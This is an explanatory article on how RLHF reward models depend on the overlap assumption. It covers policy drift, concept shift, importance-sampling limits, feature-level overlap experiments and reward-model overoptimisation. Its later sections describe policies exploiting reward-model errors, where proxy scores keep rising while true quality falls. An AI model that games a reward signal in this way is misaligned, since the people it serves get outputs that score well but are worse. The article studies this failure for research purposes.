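# How repeated training, agentic use and changing values break the overlap assumption behind reward models

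## Reward models and the overlap assumption

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI models on people's judgements when nobody can write down a formula for success. Developers ask people to compare some of a model's outputs, then fit a second model, called the reward model, to those comparisons. The reward model takes a piece of text and returns a number that stands in for human approval, and developers train the first model to score well on it. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It is now one part of a longer post-training process, alongside methods such as reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

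People label only a tiny fraction of what a model writes, and the reward model scores the rest. Treating those scores as human judgements assumes what statisticians call overlap, or positivity, which means that every case to be scored had some chance of being shown to a labeller.

Suppose a company collects labels in January on short chats. A user asks how to reset a router or word a birthday message, and a labeller picks the better of two replies. The company keeps training and extending the assistant, and by December it is an office agent that can read and send e-mail and make payments, but its reward model is still based on the January labels.

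### One round of RLHF

A training round starts with a language model that developers have already trained to answer questions by imitating good answers. This model is the first policy, meaning that it defines a probability distribution over responses *y* for any prompt *x*. It writes a reply by drawing one from that distribution. In January the company takes a set of prompts, draws two responses to each, and asks a labeller which is better. Labellers often rate the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, though developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 examples for the imitation stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

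The labels are comparisons, and the reward model has to produce scores. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of *a* beating *b* is *a*'s share of their combined strength. If each strength is written as *e* to the power of a reward *r*, the formula becomes

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

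Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The reply with the lower reward still wins sometimes, so the formula allows for labellers who disagree or make mistakes.

Developers usually build the reward model by attaching a small output layer to a copy of the language model, so that it returns a single number, *r*, for each reply. For each labelled pair they compute the loss −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)). The loss is 0.13 if the chosen reply scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training lowers the average loss over the labelled pairs, normally in a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

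Then comes the optimisation. The policy writes responses to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. No person needs to read any of these responses. With nothing else in the objective, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, often the one that the round started from:

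$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The number β sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty itself is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If the reference policy gives two replies a probability of 0.5 each and the new policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.19 nats. The measure is asymmetric, and it grows fastest where the new policy favours replies that the reference policy almost never produced. A reply that the reference policy would produce once in a thousand tries, and that the new policy produces half the time, contributes 3.1 nats.

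Most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026, according to Lambert. One reason for it bears directly on overlap. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that it stops the policy from straying too far from the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. The same paper gives the exact solution of the penalised problem, which shows how much protection to expect:

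$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where *Z*(*x*) only makes the probabilities add up to one. A response that the reference policy could never write keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. Responses that are merely rare get much less protection. With β at 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies a reply's odds against a rival by *e*¹⁰, about 22,000. The reward model's mistakes sit in that exponent too, including its mistakes about replies that labellers hardly ever saw. And the reference can be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning, in which case the penalty no longer measures distance from the policy whose replies people labelled.

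### What comparisons leave open

Adding five points to every reward leaves every probability in the Bradley-Terry formula unchanged, because the formula contains only the difference between two scores. Rafailov and colleagues show that one can even add a different amount for each prompt, as long as it depends on the prompt alone, without changing the predicted preferences or the optimal policy. A reward model can therefore learn from the January labels that one birthday message beats another, and by how much, but not whether either message is good or whether a score of 3 on the birthday prompt means the same as a score of 3 on the router prompt.

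Several reward functions will often fit the same data equally well, even with infinitely many labels. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for this ambiguity, which is harmless if all of those functions lead to the same result in the intended use. Shifting the scores prompt by prompt passes this test, at least when the policy only has to rank replies to a given prompt.

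Missing overlap can leave an ambiguity in the reward model that affects the policy. Two reward models may agree on every pair of replies that a labeller could have seen but disagree about a reply outside those pairs. More labels of the same kind would never distinguish them, and if training pushes the policy towards that reply, the two models lead to different policies. Whether an ambiguity matters can also change over time. In the setting that Skalse and colleagues analyse, the reward for a step that cannot happen in a given environment can take any value without affecting the optimal policy there. If the agent later gets a payment tool, some of those steps become possible, and their rewards can then affect which policy is optimal.

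### Preference labels as an observational study

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) use causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen under an intervention, to examine when labels determine the answer. They treat the prompt *x* and its two responses, *y* and *y*′, as a treatment, the labeller as the patient, and the label as the outcome. Every possible pair then has a potential outcome, *L*(*x*; *y*, *y*′), which equals 1 if the labeller would prefer *y* when shown that pair and 0 if the labeller would prefer *y*′.

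We observe the outcome only for the pair that was shown. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, explains how a randomised experiment gets around the same problem with medical or social treatments. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so each can stand in for the other. Companies often collect preference data without such a design. A user types a question, sees two replies and clicks on one. The data are therefore observational, and three assumptions must take the place of randomisation.

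The first is consistency, which means that the recorded label is the potential outcome for the pair that the labeller was assigned, or *L* = *L*(*X*; *Y*, *Y*′). When someone compares two replies to the router question and clicks on the left one, the click has to record that person's choice between exactly those two texts. It doesn't if the interface cuts off the longer reply after ten lines. Bulbulia notes that the condition looks straightforward but becomes hard to meet when what is called a single treatment comes in several versions.

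Unconfoundedness requires that the pair a person sees is unrelated to what that person likes, or formally that *L*(*x*; *y*, *y*′) is independent of (*X*, *Y*, *Y*′). People who write their own prompts and then judge the replies can easily break this assumption. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive replies full of jargon, and prefer such replies because of their profession. A reward model fitted to their choices could then reward jargon in replies to lay patients. Assigning prompts at random would prevent this confounding, but it is awkward in longer chats. Lambert observes that a conversation has to continue in real time, so it is hardly practical to have one person write the prompts and another choose between the replies. The alternative is to record the relevant trait of each user and compare users who share it, which only works if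 users of every kind could have seen every pair.

Which leads to positivity. Each combination of prompt and responses must have had a probability strictly between zero and one of reaching a labeller:

$$0 < P(X=x,\, Y=y,\, Y'=y') < 1 \quad \text{for all } x, y, y'.$$

Say the January team threw out every prompt about tax before labelling began. Any pair of replies about tax then had a probability of zero, and another million labels gathered under the same rule would not change that. (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar keep the word "overlap" for the version of the condition that must hold within each kind of user. Elsewhere the two terms are mostly interchangeable.)

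Under all three assumptions together, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X=x,\, Y=y,\, Y'=y'].$$

The left side is the share of people who would prefer *y* if shown this pair, and the right side is the share who did prefer it among those who saw the pair. The two are equal because of three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that the people who saw the pair have the same average preference about it as everybody else. Positivity guarantees that there is such a group to average over, since a conditional expectation is undefined when the condition has probability zero. Consistency allows the recorded labels to replace the potential outcomes. Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula then turns the share into a reward difference. If 75% of labellers chose *a* over *b*, then *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) = log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. This calculation does not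 depend on how a neural network extends its scores to unfamiliar text.

Even where the result applies, it gives only an average, which can hide a minority with opposite tastes, and assigning prompts at random does not fix that. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also stress that the assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. This matters because language data cannot realistically satisfy positivity in its literal form. The labelled pairs are a tiny fraction of all possible pairs, and often only one person has scored each. A reward model handles new text by relying on features it shares with labelled text, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define and test a weaker condition, latent positivity, which requires overlap only in those features. A pair that could not have been labelled may therefore still get the right score, but this depends on how the reward model generalises, which cannot be checked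 from the labels alone.

### Changed cases and changed judgements

Data can go out of date because the cases change, which is called covariate shift, or because the rule for judging them changes, which is called concept shift or concept drift. If *x* is the whole case, *y* its label, *p* the distribution behind the labels and *q* the distribution in later use, then covariate shift means *q*(*x*) ≠ *p*(*x*) with *q*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*), and concept shift means *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) with *q*(*y* | *x*) ≠ *p*(*y* | *x*). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) illustrates concept shift with a newspaper article that counts as local news in one city and world news in another.

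For the office agent, covariate shift would mean more questions about invoices and fewer about birthdays, with people judging any given reply as they did in January. The old judgements would still be valid, and overlap determines whether there are any for the new cases. Under concept shift, an old label can be wrong even for the text it was attached to. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that predicts students' performance, calls this perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because the link from case to label is what a supervised model tries to estimate.

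Without overlap, a change in the cases (covariate shift) is hard to distinguish from a change in how people judge them (concept shift). *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing definition of concept shift breaks down when the old and new data do not share support, meaning that some cases are possible in one and impossible in the other. Measuring a change in judgement requires an old and a new verdict on the same case, and payment approvals have no old verdict. If office staff in December dislike how the agent handles invoices, nobody can tell from the January labels whether people's standards changed or the reward model was wrong about invoices from the start.

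Concept shift is also a failure of positivity if the date of the judgement counts as part of the case, because a December judgement had no chance of appearing among labels collected in January.

### The assistant in December

The January labels suit the standard RLHF setting, which Lambert describes as one where a single prompt and completion make up a whole episode. By December, the labels no longer fit the assistant's cases, for four reasons. Eleven months of training have changed the policy, so the assistant now routinely writes replies that the January model would have produced very rarely or never. Its new tools allow actions that could not have occurred in a January chat, such as forwarding a contract or paying a supplier. A single task can run to hundreds of steps, each depending on earlier ones, while the longest labelled exchange lasted a few turns. The people it works for have also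 changed their minds about some things, so a chatty reply that won its comparison in January would lose it now.

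## Structural, practical and feature-level failures of overlap

No labeller in January judged a payment, because the assistant could not make one. This is a structural failure of overlap, because the labelling process gave payments a probability of zero. Probably no labeller judged a birthday message in Latin either, but only because the January model hardly ever wrote one. This is a practical failure, because some Latin messages would have turned up if the company had collected enough labels. The reward model will return a score for both payments and Latin messages, despite having no labels for either.

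### Impossible cases and rare cases

The distinction comes from epidemiology, where researchers usually call structural failures deterministic and practical ones stochastic or random. In *Positivity*, Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) give the example of a study on how pregnancy affects heart disease among everyone living in the United States. Many of these people cannot become pregnant, so they have no outcome under pregnancy to average, and a larger survey would not produce one.

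Medical rules and laws can have the same effect as biology, and *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) lists contraindications and illegal treatments among the structural causes. Dates can also have this effect. *Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies* uses patients' records to compare natalizumab and fingolimod, two drugs for multiple sclerosis. One version of the analysis included patients from the years before fingolimod was available, who had no chance of receiving it. Its results were the most variable and the furthest from the main analysis. A reward model has a similar problem if it scores payments but was trained on labels from before the payment tool existed.

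Bulbulia illustrates a practical failure with an imagined study of whether going to religious services every week makes people give more to charity. Anyone could start going weekly, but if few people do so within a year, the group of new attenders may be too small to learn anything from.

Structural and practical failures can look identical in the data. Zivich and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up sample of 246 people, in which 15 share a certain combination of traits and all 15 received the treatment. People with those traits may always receive it, or each may have had a 1% chance of going untreated and the sample happened to include nobody who did. Zivich and colleagues call the second case unlucky, but it would happen 86% of the time in a group of 15. To tell the two apart, one has to know how doctors assigned the treatment. An AI company is better placed than most epidemiologists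 because it ran the labelling process itself, so it can look up which prompts it filtered out, which tools the model had and which version wrote the replies.

Which remedies will work depends on the type of failure. Zivich and colleagues describe structural failures as a problem of identifiability (whether even unlimited data would determine the answer) and practical failures as a problem of estimability (whether the data allow a stable estimate). Collecting more data helps with a practical failure, though sometimes very slowly. If the January model writes one birthday message in a million in Latin, collecting ten examples will take about ten million messages. For a structural failure, researchers can narrow the question to cases that could have occurred, accept upper and lower bounds on the answer, or assume a formula that connects the missing cases to the observed ones. These remedies also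 work for practical failures.

Some cases fall in between. Doctors avoid giving penicillin to allergic patients but sometimes make mistakes, so an allergic patient's chance of receiving it is slightly above zero. Zivich and colleagues are still willing to call this a structural failure. Their definition of overlap requires each probability to be at least some small positive number ε, and how small ε may be depends on knowledge of the subject.

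### The full-support objection

One objection is that overlap always holds, because the January model could have written anything the December model writes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero. The probability of a reply is the product of these probabilities, so every possible reply also has a probability above zero.

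This argument covers only replies, but a case also includes a prompt. Although the model could write any sentence about tax, the data still lacks the tax prompts that the company threw out. The argument also doesn't cover what an agent receives from its tools. The December agent's case includes an inbox full of unpaid invoices, which no January chat could have contained. Even for replies, the argument can fail, because many systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which makes some probabilities exactly zero.

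Even if every case did have a positive probability, the reward differences might be impossible to estimate. The formal overlap condition would hold, and under the other assumptions, infinitely many labels would determine every difference. But *What can be estimated?* (Maclaren and Nicholson, 2019) shows that identifiability is not enough for estimation, even in principle. Estimation also requires stability, which means that a tiny uncertainty about the distribution behind the data leaves only a small uncertainty about the answer. Some identified quantities have no estimator with this property.

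The trouble starts when the new policy produces some replies far more often than the old policy did. A tiny probability alone is not a problem, because every long text has one. If the model gave each token in an ordinary 200-token January reply a 30% chance, the chance of getting exactly that reply was about 10⁻¹⁰⁵. Scoring replies like it is not a concern, because the labels include many similar ones that were just as improbable.

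### Density ratios and effective sample size

The density ratio measures this directly. If *p* is the distribution behind the labelled cases and *q* is the distribution under the current policy, the ratio for a case *c* is

$$w(c) = \frac{q(c)}{p(c)}.$$

A case with a ratio of 50 is fifty times as common now as it was among the labels. The ratio is very large in a practical failure and undefined in a structural one, where *p*(*c*) is zero.

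Statisticians use these ratios in importance sampling, which estimates an average under *q* from cases drawn from *p*. Each case counts *w* times, so the types that are rare in the sample but common in later use get more weight. Some methods for training reward models weight the labels in the same way. The price is that a few heavily weighted labels can dominate the result. If every label carries equal noise with variance *s*², an ordinary average of *m* labels has variance *s*²/*m*, and a weighted average of *n* labels has variance *s*² Σ*w*ᵢ² / (Σ*w*ᵢ)². Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

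$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Equal weights make this *n*. If one label has all the weight, it is 1.

Suppose 1% of January replies contained a table and half of December's do. Replies with a table get a weight of 50, and the rest get about 0.505. In a typical sample of 100,000 labelled January replies, the weighted labels are equivalent to about 3,960 equally weighted ones. Only about 1,000 of the labels are for replies with tables, and those have to represent half of the assistant's December replies.

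A more general result needs only the KL divergence. Under *p*, the average of *w* is always 1, because the probabilities in *q* add up to 1. With many labels, the effective fraction *n*_eff/*n* therefore approaches 1/E_*p*[*w*²]. The denominator can be rewritten as an average under the new policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[w^2] = \sum_c p(c)\,\frac{q(c)^2}{p(c)^2} = \sum_c q(c)\,w(c) = \mathbb{E}_q[w].$$

Jensen's inequality implies that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Writing *w* as *e* to the power log *w* then gives

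$$\mathbb{E}_q[w] = \mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{\log w}\big] \;\ge\; e^{\,\mathbb{E}_q[\log w]} = e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \le e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p)}.$$

A preference label compares two responses. If each policy draws them independently and the prompts stay the same, the ratio for the pair is the product of the ratios for its two responses. The divergence therefore doubles, so the bound becomes exp(−2KL), where KL is the divergence for a single response.

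With 100,000 labelled pairs, this leaves at most about 13,500 effective pairs once the policy has moved by 1 nat, and at most 4.5 at 5 nats. The maximum falls below one pair just before 6 nats and is 0.0002 at 10 nats. When it is below one, the labels will usually contain none of the pairs that matter most under the new policy.

These are upper limits, and the actual number of effective replies can be far lower. In the example with tables, the divergence is 1.6 nats, which would allow up to 19,900 effective replies out of 100,000, five times the actual number. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) warns that a poorly chosen sampling distribution can even give an estimate with infinite variance.

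Variance can be too harsh a test. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the sample size calculated from the variance is often much larger than good performance requires. The size they derive is still the exponential of the KL divergence. When log *w* does not vary too much around its average, a sample of roughly that size is both necessary and sufficient for accurate estimates in general. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives necessary conditions from several measures of divergence, including KL. For pairs whose responses have each moved by 5 nats, Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule gives about 22,000 labels, so 100,000 would be a little over the threshold. At 10 nats each, it gives 485 million.

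An effective sample size computed from the labels themselves can be far too high. In the Latin example, if the company labelled 200,000 birthday messages, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being in Latin, and half of the December messages are in Latin, there is an 82% chance that the sample contains no Latin at all. Every label then has a weight of about 0.5, and because the weights are equal, the formula gives an effective sample size of 200,000. The true value of *n*/E_*p*[*w*²] is 0.8. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn about this type of check because a variance estimate made from the sample is itself unreliable when the weights are very uneven.

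### Strict overlap and long texts

Researchers who want reliable estimates from finite data usually assume more than a positive probability. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines a stronger condition, strict overlap, for studies with a treated and an untreated group. Strict overlap requires that, for some fixed η above zero, the probability of treatment lies between η and 1 − η for every combination of covariates (the characteristics researchers record about each person, such as age or blood pressure).

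Strict overlap is a much stronger condition than full support. If a single covariate follows a normal distribution in both groups, with slightly different means, every value is possible in both groups, so ordinary overlap holds. But the ratio of the two densities grows without limit in the tails, so strict overlap fails. D'Amour and colleagues point out that strict overlap can hold here only if the two distributions are identical.

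With many covariates the condition becomes much more demanding. To apply the result to a reward model, mix equal numbers of labelled January replies and new December replies, and treat each token as a covariate. "Treatment" now means coming from the December policy. Strict overlap implies that nobody, using any test, can tell from the text which month a reply comes from with an accuracy above 1 − η. It also limits the KL divergence between the two sets. For groups of equal size, D'Amour and colleagues show that

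$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le (1-2\eta)\,\log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

With η at 0.1 the limit is 1.8 nats, and with η at 0.01 it is 4.5 nats. The number of covariates does not appear in this formula. The divergence itself, however, is a sum with one term for each covariate:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_q\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(c_k \mid c_{1:k-1})\,\|\,p(c_k \mid c_{1:k-1})\big)\Big].$$

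Here *c*ₖ is the *k*-th token, and each term is the extra evidence that this token gives about where the text came from, once the earlier tokens are known. No term can be negative, so if the total must stay under a fixed limit, the average term must shrink towards zero as the text gets longer.

At η = 0.01, the limit for a 300-token reply averages only 0.015 nats per token. If the January model chose between two words with equal probability at each step, and the December model chose one of them 65% of the time, no single word would look out of place, but the shift would be 0.046 nats per token, or almost 14 nats over the whole reply. An agent's episode adds many more terms because it contains a long series of actions.

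Medical studies run into this problem with a few hundred covariates, and a chatbot's reply can easily have more tokens than that. Text is also an extreme case because reinforcement learning repeatedly pushes the policy in the same direction, whereas doctors do not choose treatments in order to make the treated and untreated groups look different. If the reward model favours warm replies, training can make every sentence a bit warmer, and the evidence of which policy wrote the reply accumulates with each sentence.

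When overlap is poor, epidemiologists often trim the sample, dropping people whose probability of treatment is within a small threshold η of zero or one. The equivalent for a reward model would be to use it only on replies that could plausibly have come from either month. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of cases left after trimming is at most the best possible classifier's error rate divided by η. If a classifier can tell January replies from December ones with 99.9% accuracy, trimming at η = 0.01 keeps no more than 10% of the replies.

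### Overlap in the features people judge

These figures imply that no reward model should work for long after its labels were collected, because the calculations assume that a judgement of one text provides no information about any other. But people's judgements of similar texts are related. A labeller who prefers a clear answer about routers would probably still prefer it with two words swapped.

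The latent positivity of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar makes this idea precise. Suppose there is a function *g* that reduces each prompt and response to a set of features *z*. Some features depend only on the prompt, such as its topic. Others also depend on the response, such as whether it is correct, how long it is and whether it follows instructions. Latent positivity, or feature-level overlap, requires every combination of these features to have a probability strictly between zero and one in the labelled pairs:

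$$0 < P(Z^X = z^X,\; Z^T = z^T,\; Z'^T = z'^T) < 1.$$

*Z*^*X* stands for the features of the prompt, and *Z*^*T* and *Z*′^*T* for those of the two responses. Under a companion assumption, latent sufficiency, these features capture everything about the texts that affects the reward. If both assumptions hold, along with consistency and unconfoundedness, the preference for a pair that no labeller has seen equals the average preference for labelled pairs with the same features. The labelled January data then need to include messages that answer the same kind of prompt as a December birthday message and are equally warm, equally long and so on, but they need not include the exact message.

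The KL divergence shows how much this can help. It splits into the change in the features and the change in wording among texts that share the same features:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_Z\|p_Z) + \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid z)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid z)\big)\Big].$$

If the features are sufficient, the second term is harmless. Suppose each response has moved by 10 nats, and 9.5 of those are changes in wording that nobody cares about. The remaining 0.5 nats allow up to 36,800 effective pairs out of 100,000, whereas the full 10 nats would leave practically none.

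D'Amour and colleagues discuss a similar idea from medical statistics, the "prognostic score", which is a summary of the covariates that contains everything relevant to the patient's outcome. Researchers who have such a score need strict overlap only in the score, which is often a weaker requirement than overlap in all the covariates.

The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. A longer list of features is more likely to include everything that people care about, but some combinations will then be missing from the labels. For the office agent, an obvious feature is whether a response moves money. No January response did, so feature-level overlap fails if this feature is included. Leaving it out formally restores overlap, but requires assuming that people do not care whether the assistant spends their money. The January labels cannot be used to test that assumption, because the feature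 never varied in them.

Overlap in each feature separately is also not enough, because the data must cover combinations of features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that complete answers usually need some length, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare. Labeled data may therefore include many complete answers and many succinct ones but little evidence of how people judge the two qualities together. Reward models also aren't given a list of features. They have to learn them from the text, and may learn a feature such as length, which tends to accompany quality but isn't the same thing. How often reward models learn features that carry over to new cases is an empirical question.

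### Two tests of missing feature combinations

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran two experiments on this. The first used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each response has scores from 0 to 5 for qualities that include truthfulness and following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and computed the preference labels from it without human judgement, so they knew the right answer for every pair. The reward model was trained only on the texts and the labels.

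They then built four training sets of 15,000 pairs. In the first, which reply was more truthful was uncorrelated with which followed instructions better. In the others, the correlation was 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. For the shifted test, they used only pairs in which one reply was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on unseen pairs of the same kind | Accuracy on the shifted test |
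|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. The middle column barely changes, so a developer who tested the reward model only on fresh examples of the same kind would notice almost nothing. On the shifted test, accuracy falls from 64.5% to 57.8%. The gap between the two columns is already 4.8 points when the qualities are uncorrelated, probably because conflicting pairs are harder, since each reply's advantage partly cancels the other's. The correlation widens the gap to 9.8 points.

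Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that this was a near-violation of feature-level overlap, not a strict one. Conflicting pairs remained possible at every correlation, so unlimited data would have identified the right reward. If the score differences followed a normal distribution, about 14% of pairs would conflict at a correlation of 0.9, which is more than 2,000 of the 15,000. The conflicting pairs were still too few for this reward model to learn reliably how the two qualities trade off. The two qualities are also strongly correlated in UltraFeedback as a whole, at 0.63, so the condition is not artificial.

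The second experiment comes closer to a structural failure. It used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which labellers judged how helpful responses were in one part and how harmless they were in another. Helpfulness labellers mostly saw requests for assistance, while harmlessness labellers saw attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The original data doesn't show how someone concerned with harmlessness would judge a reply to an ordinary request. Other researchers filled this gap with synthetic labels, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the extended dataset to vary how often the type of prompt matched the labeller's objective.

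They trained three reward models on 30,000 examples for each degree of matching. The simplest received the objective as an extra input. Another had a shared representation of the text and a separate output for each objective. The last added a training penalty that discouraged the shared representation from revealing which objective the labeller had. They then tested all three on mismatched examples, such as requests for assistance judged for harmlessness.

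When prompts matched objectives only half the time, so that prompt type could not be used to predict the objective, the three models got 60.0%, 62.9% and 63.7% of the mismatched examples right. When they always matched, as in the original dataset, all three fell below 55%. Accuracy on matched examples still reached 68.4%, so ordinary testing would again have missed the problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say only that feature-level overlap was "likely violated" here, since nobody knows the true features. In both experiments they trained small networks on fixed outputs from the language model Llama-3-8B, so a fully trained reward model might do better.

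When 10% of the training examples were mismatched, the model with the extra penalty scored 58.9% on the mismatched test, three points above the simplest of the three designs. When none were, it scored 53.5%, slightly below the simplest design's 54.9%. Its advantage therefore depended on having some mismatched examples to train on.

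## Policy drift while a reward model is being optimised

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar fixed their test cases in advance. In RLHF, the policy generates the cases that the reward model scores, and every update changes the policy. Overlap can therefore shrink within a single training round, even if the users, the prompts and people's tastes stay the same.

### One round, update by update

When the January round begins, the policy is the model whose replies people labelled, so the reward model scores the kind of text it learned from. A common training algorithm draws eight replies to a prompt and scores them. It then makes replies that score above the batch's average more probable and those below it less probable, and draws the next eight from the adjusted policy. If warm birthday messages score slightly better, the next batch is slightly warmer and its average score is higher, so a message has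 to be warmer still to be made more probable. The reward model stays the same throughout. After enough updates, most of the messages it scores are at least as warm as the warmest few that labellers saw.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that without a KL penalty, divergence from the starting policy grows roughly with the square of the number of updates, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the divergence. The upper limit on the effective sample size falls exponentially as the divergence grows.

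### Selection for overestimates

Optimisation moves the policy towards replies that score highly, either because they are good or because the reward model scores them too high, so it favours errors of overestimation. A policy can also drift for reasons unrelated to the reward model. If the company fine-tuned the assistant on a new style guide, the reward model would score some of the new replies wrongly, but nothing would push those errors in one direction.

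Gao and colleagues give a simple model of this, in which the score is the true quality plus an independent error. Suppose both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, and call their variances *v*_quality and *v*_error. A reply with score *s* then has an expected quality of

$$\frac{v_{\text{quality}}}{v_{\text{quality}} + v_{\text{error}}}\; s.$$

If quality and error both have a standard deviation of one, the fraction is one half. The highest-scoring of 1,000 replies has an expected score of 4.6, of which 2.3 is quality and 2.3 is error. A reply picked at random has an expected error of zero.

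The winner is still far better than an average reply. Under these assumptions more optimisation always helps, though by less than the scores suggest. For quality to fall, the errors have to be distributed differently, for instance by being much larger where labels are thin. Say one reply in 1,000 is an odd one, such as a birthday message that repeats a single phrase twenty times. Its true quality is −2, but the reward model has seen almost nothing like it and gives it a 5. The reward model scores all other replies perfectly, and their quality follows the same normal distribution as before. Picking the highest-scoring reply then gives these results:

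| Replies to choose from | Chance that an odd one is among them | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.50 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | −2.00 |

The reward model correctly judges 99.9% of the starting policy's replies, so a test on fresh January replies would barely detect the problem. But picking the reply it scores highest out of 1,000 will select one it has misjudged most of the time.

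### Overoptimisation with a gold model

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure when true quality starts to fall, but using human labels would have required far too many of them. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT work instead, and treated its scores as the truth. With it they labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, then optimised policies against these smaller models. Because the gold model could score any reply, they could use its scores to track quality throughout optimisation.

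They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* replies from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The score from the smaller model kept rising in both cases, while the gold score rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

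where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method (β here has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty). The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back at zero, the quality of the starting policy, at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and takes about 7.4 times the peak divergence to fall back to zero. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, which is about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000, or 10 nats.

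Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell later and more gently. More labels also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Policy size had little effect on where the peak came. The same curve appeared in methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4, and found that the reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic fit.

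Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies outside the reward model's training distribution, and the part of the gap present from the start to selection for noise. This is their interpretation of the two constants, and they did not test it separately. A falling curve rules out the simple model with normal errors, but heavier-tailed errors could also make the curve fall, even among replies that the labels cover.

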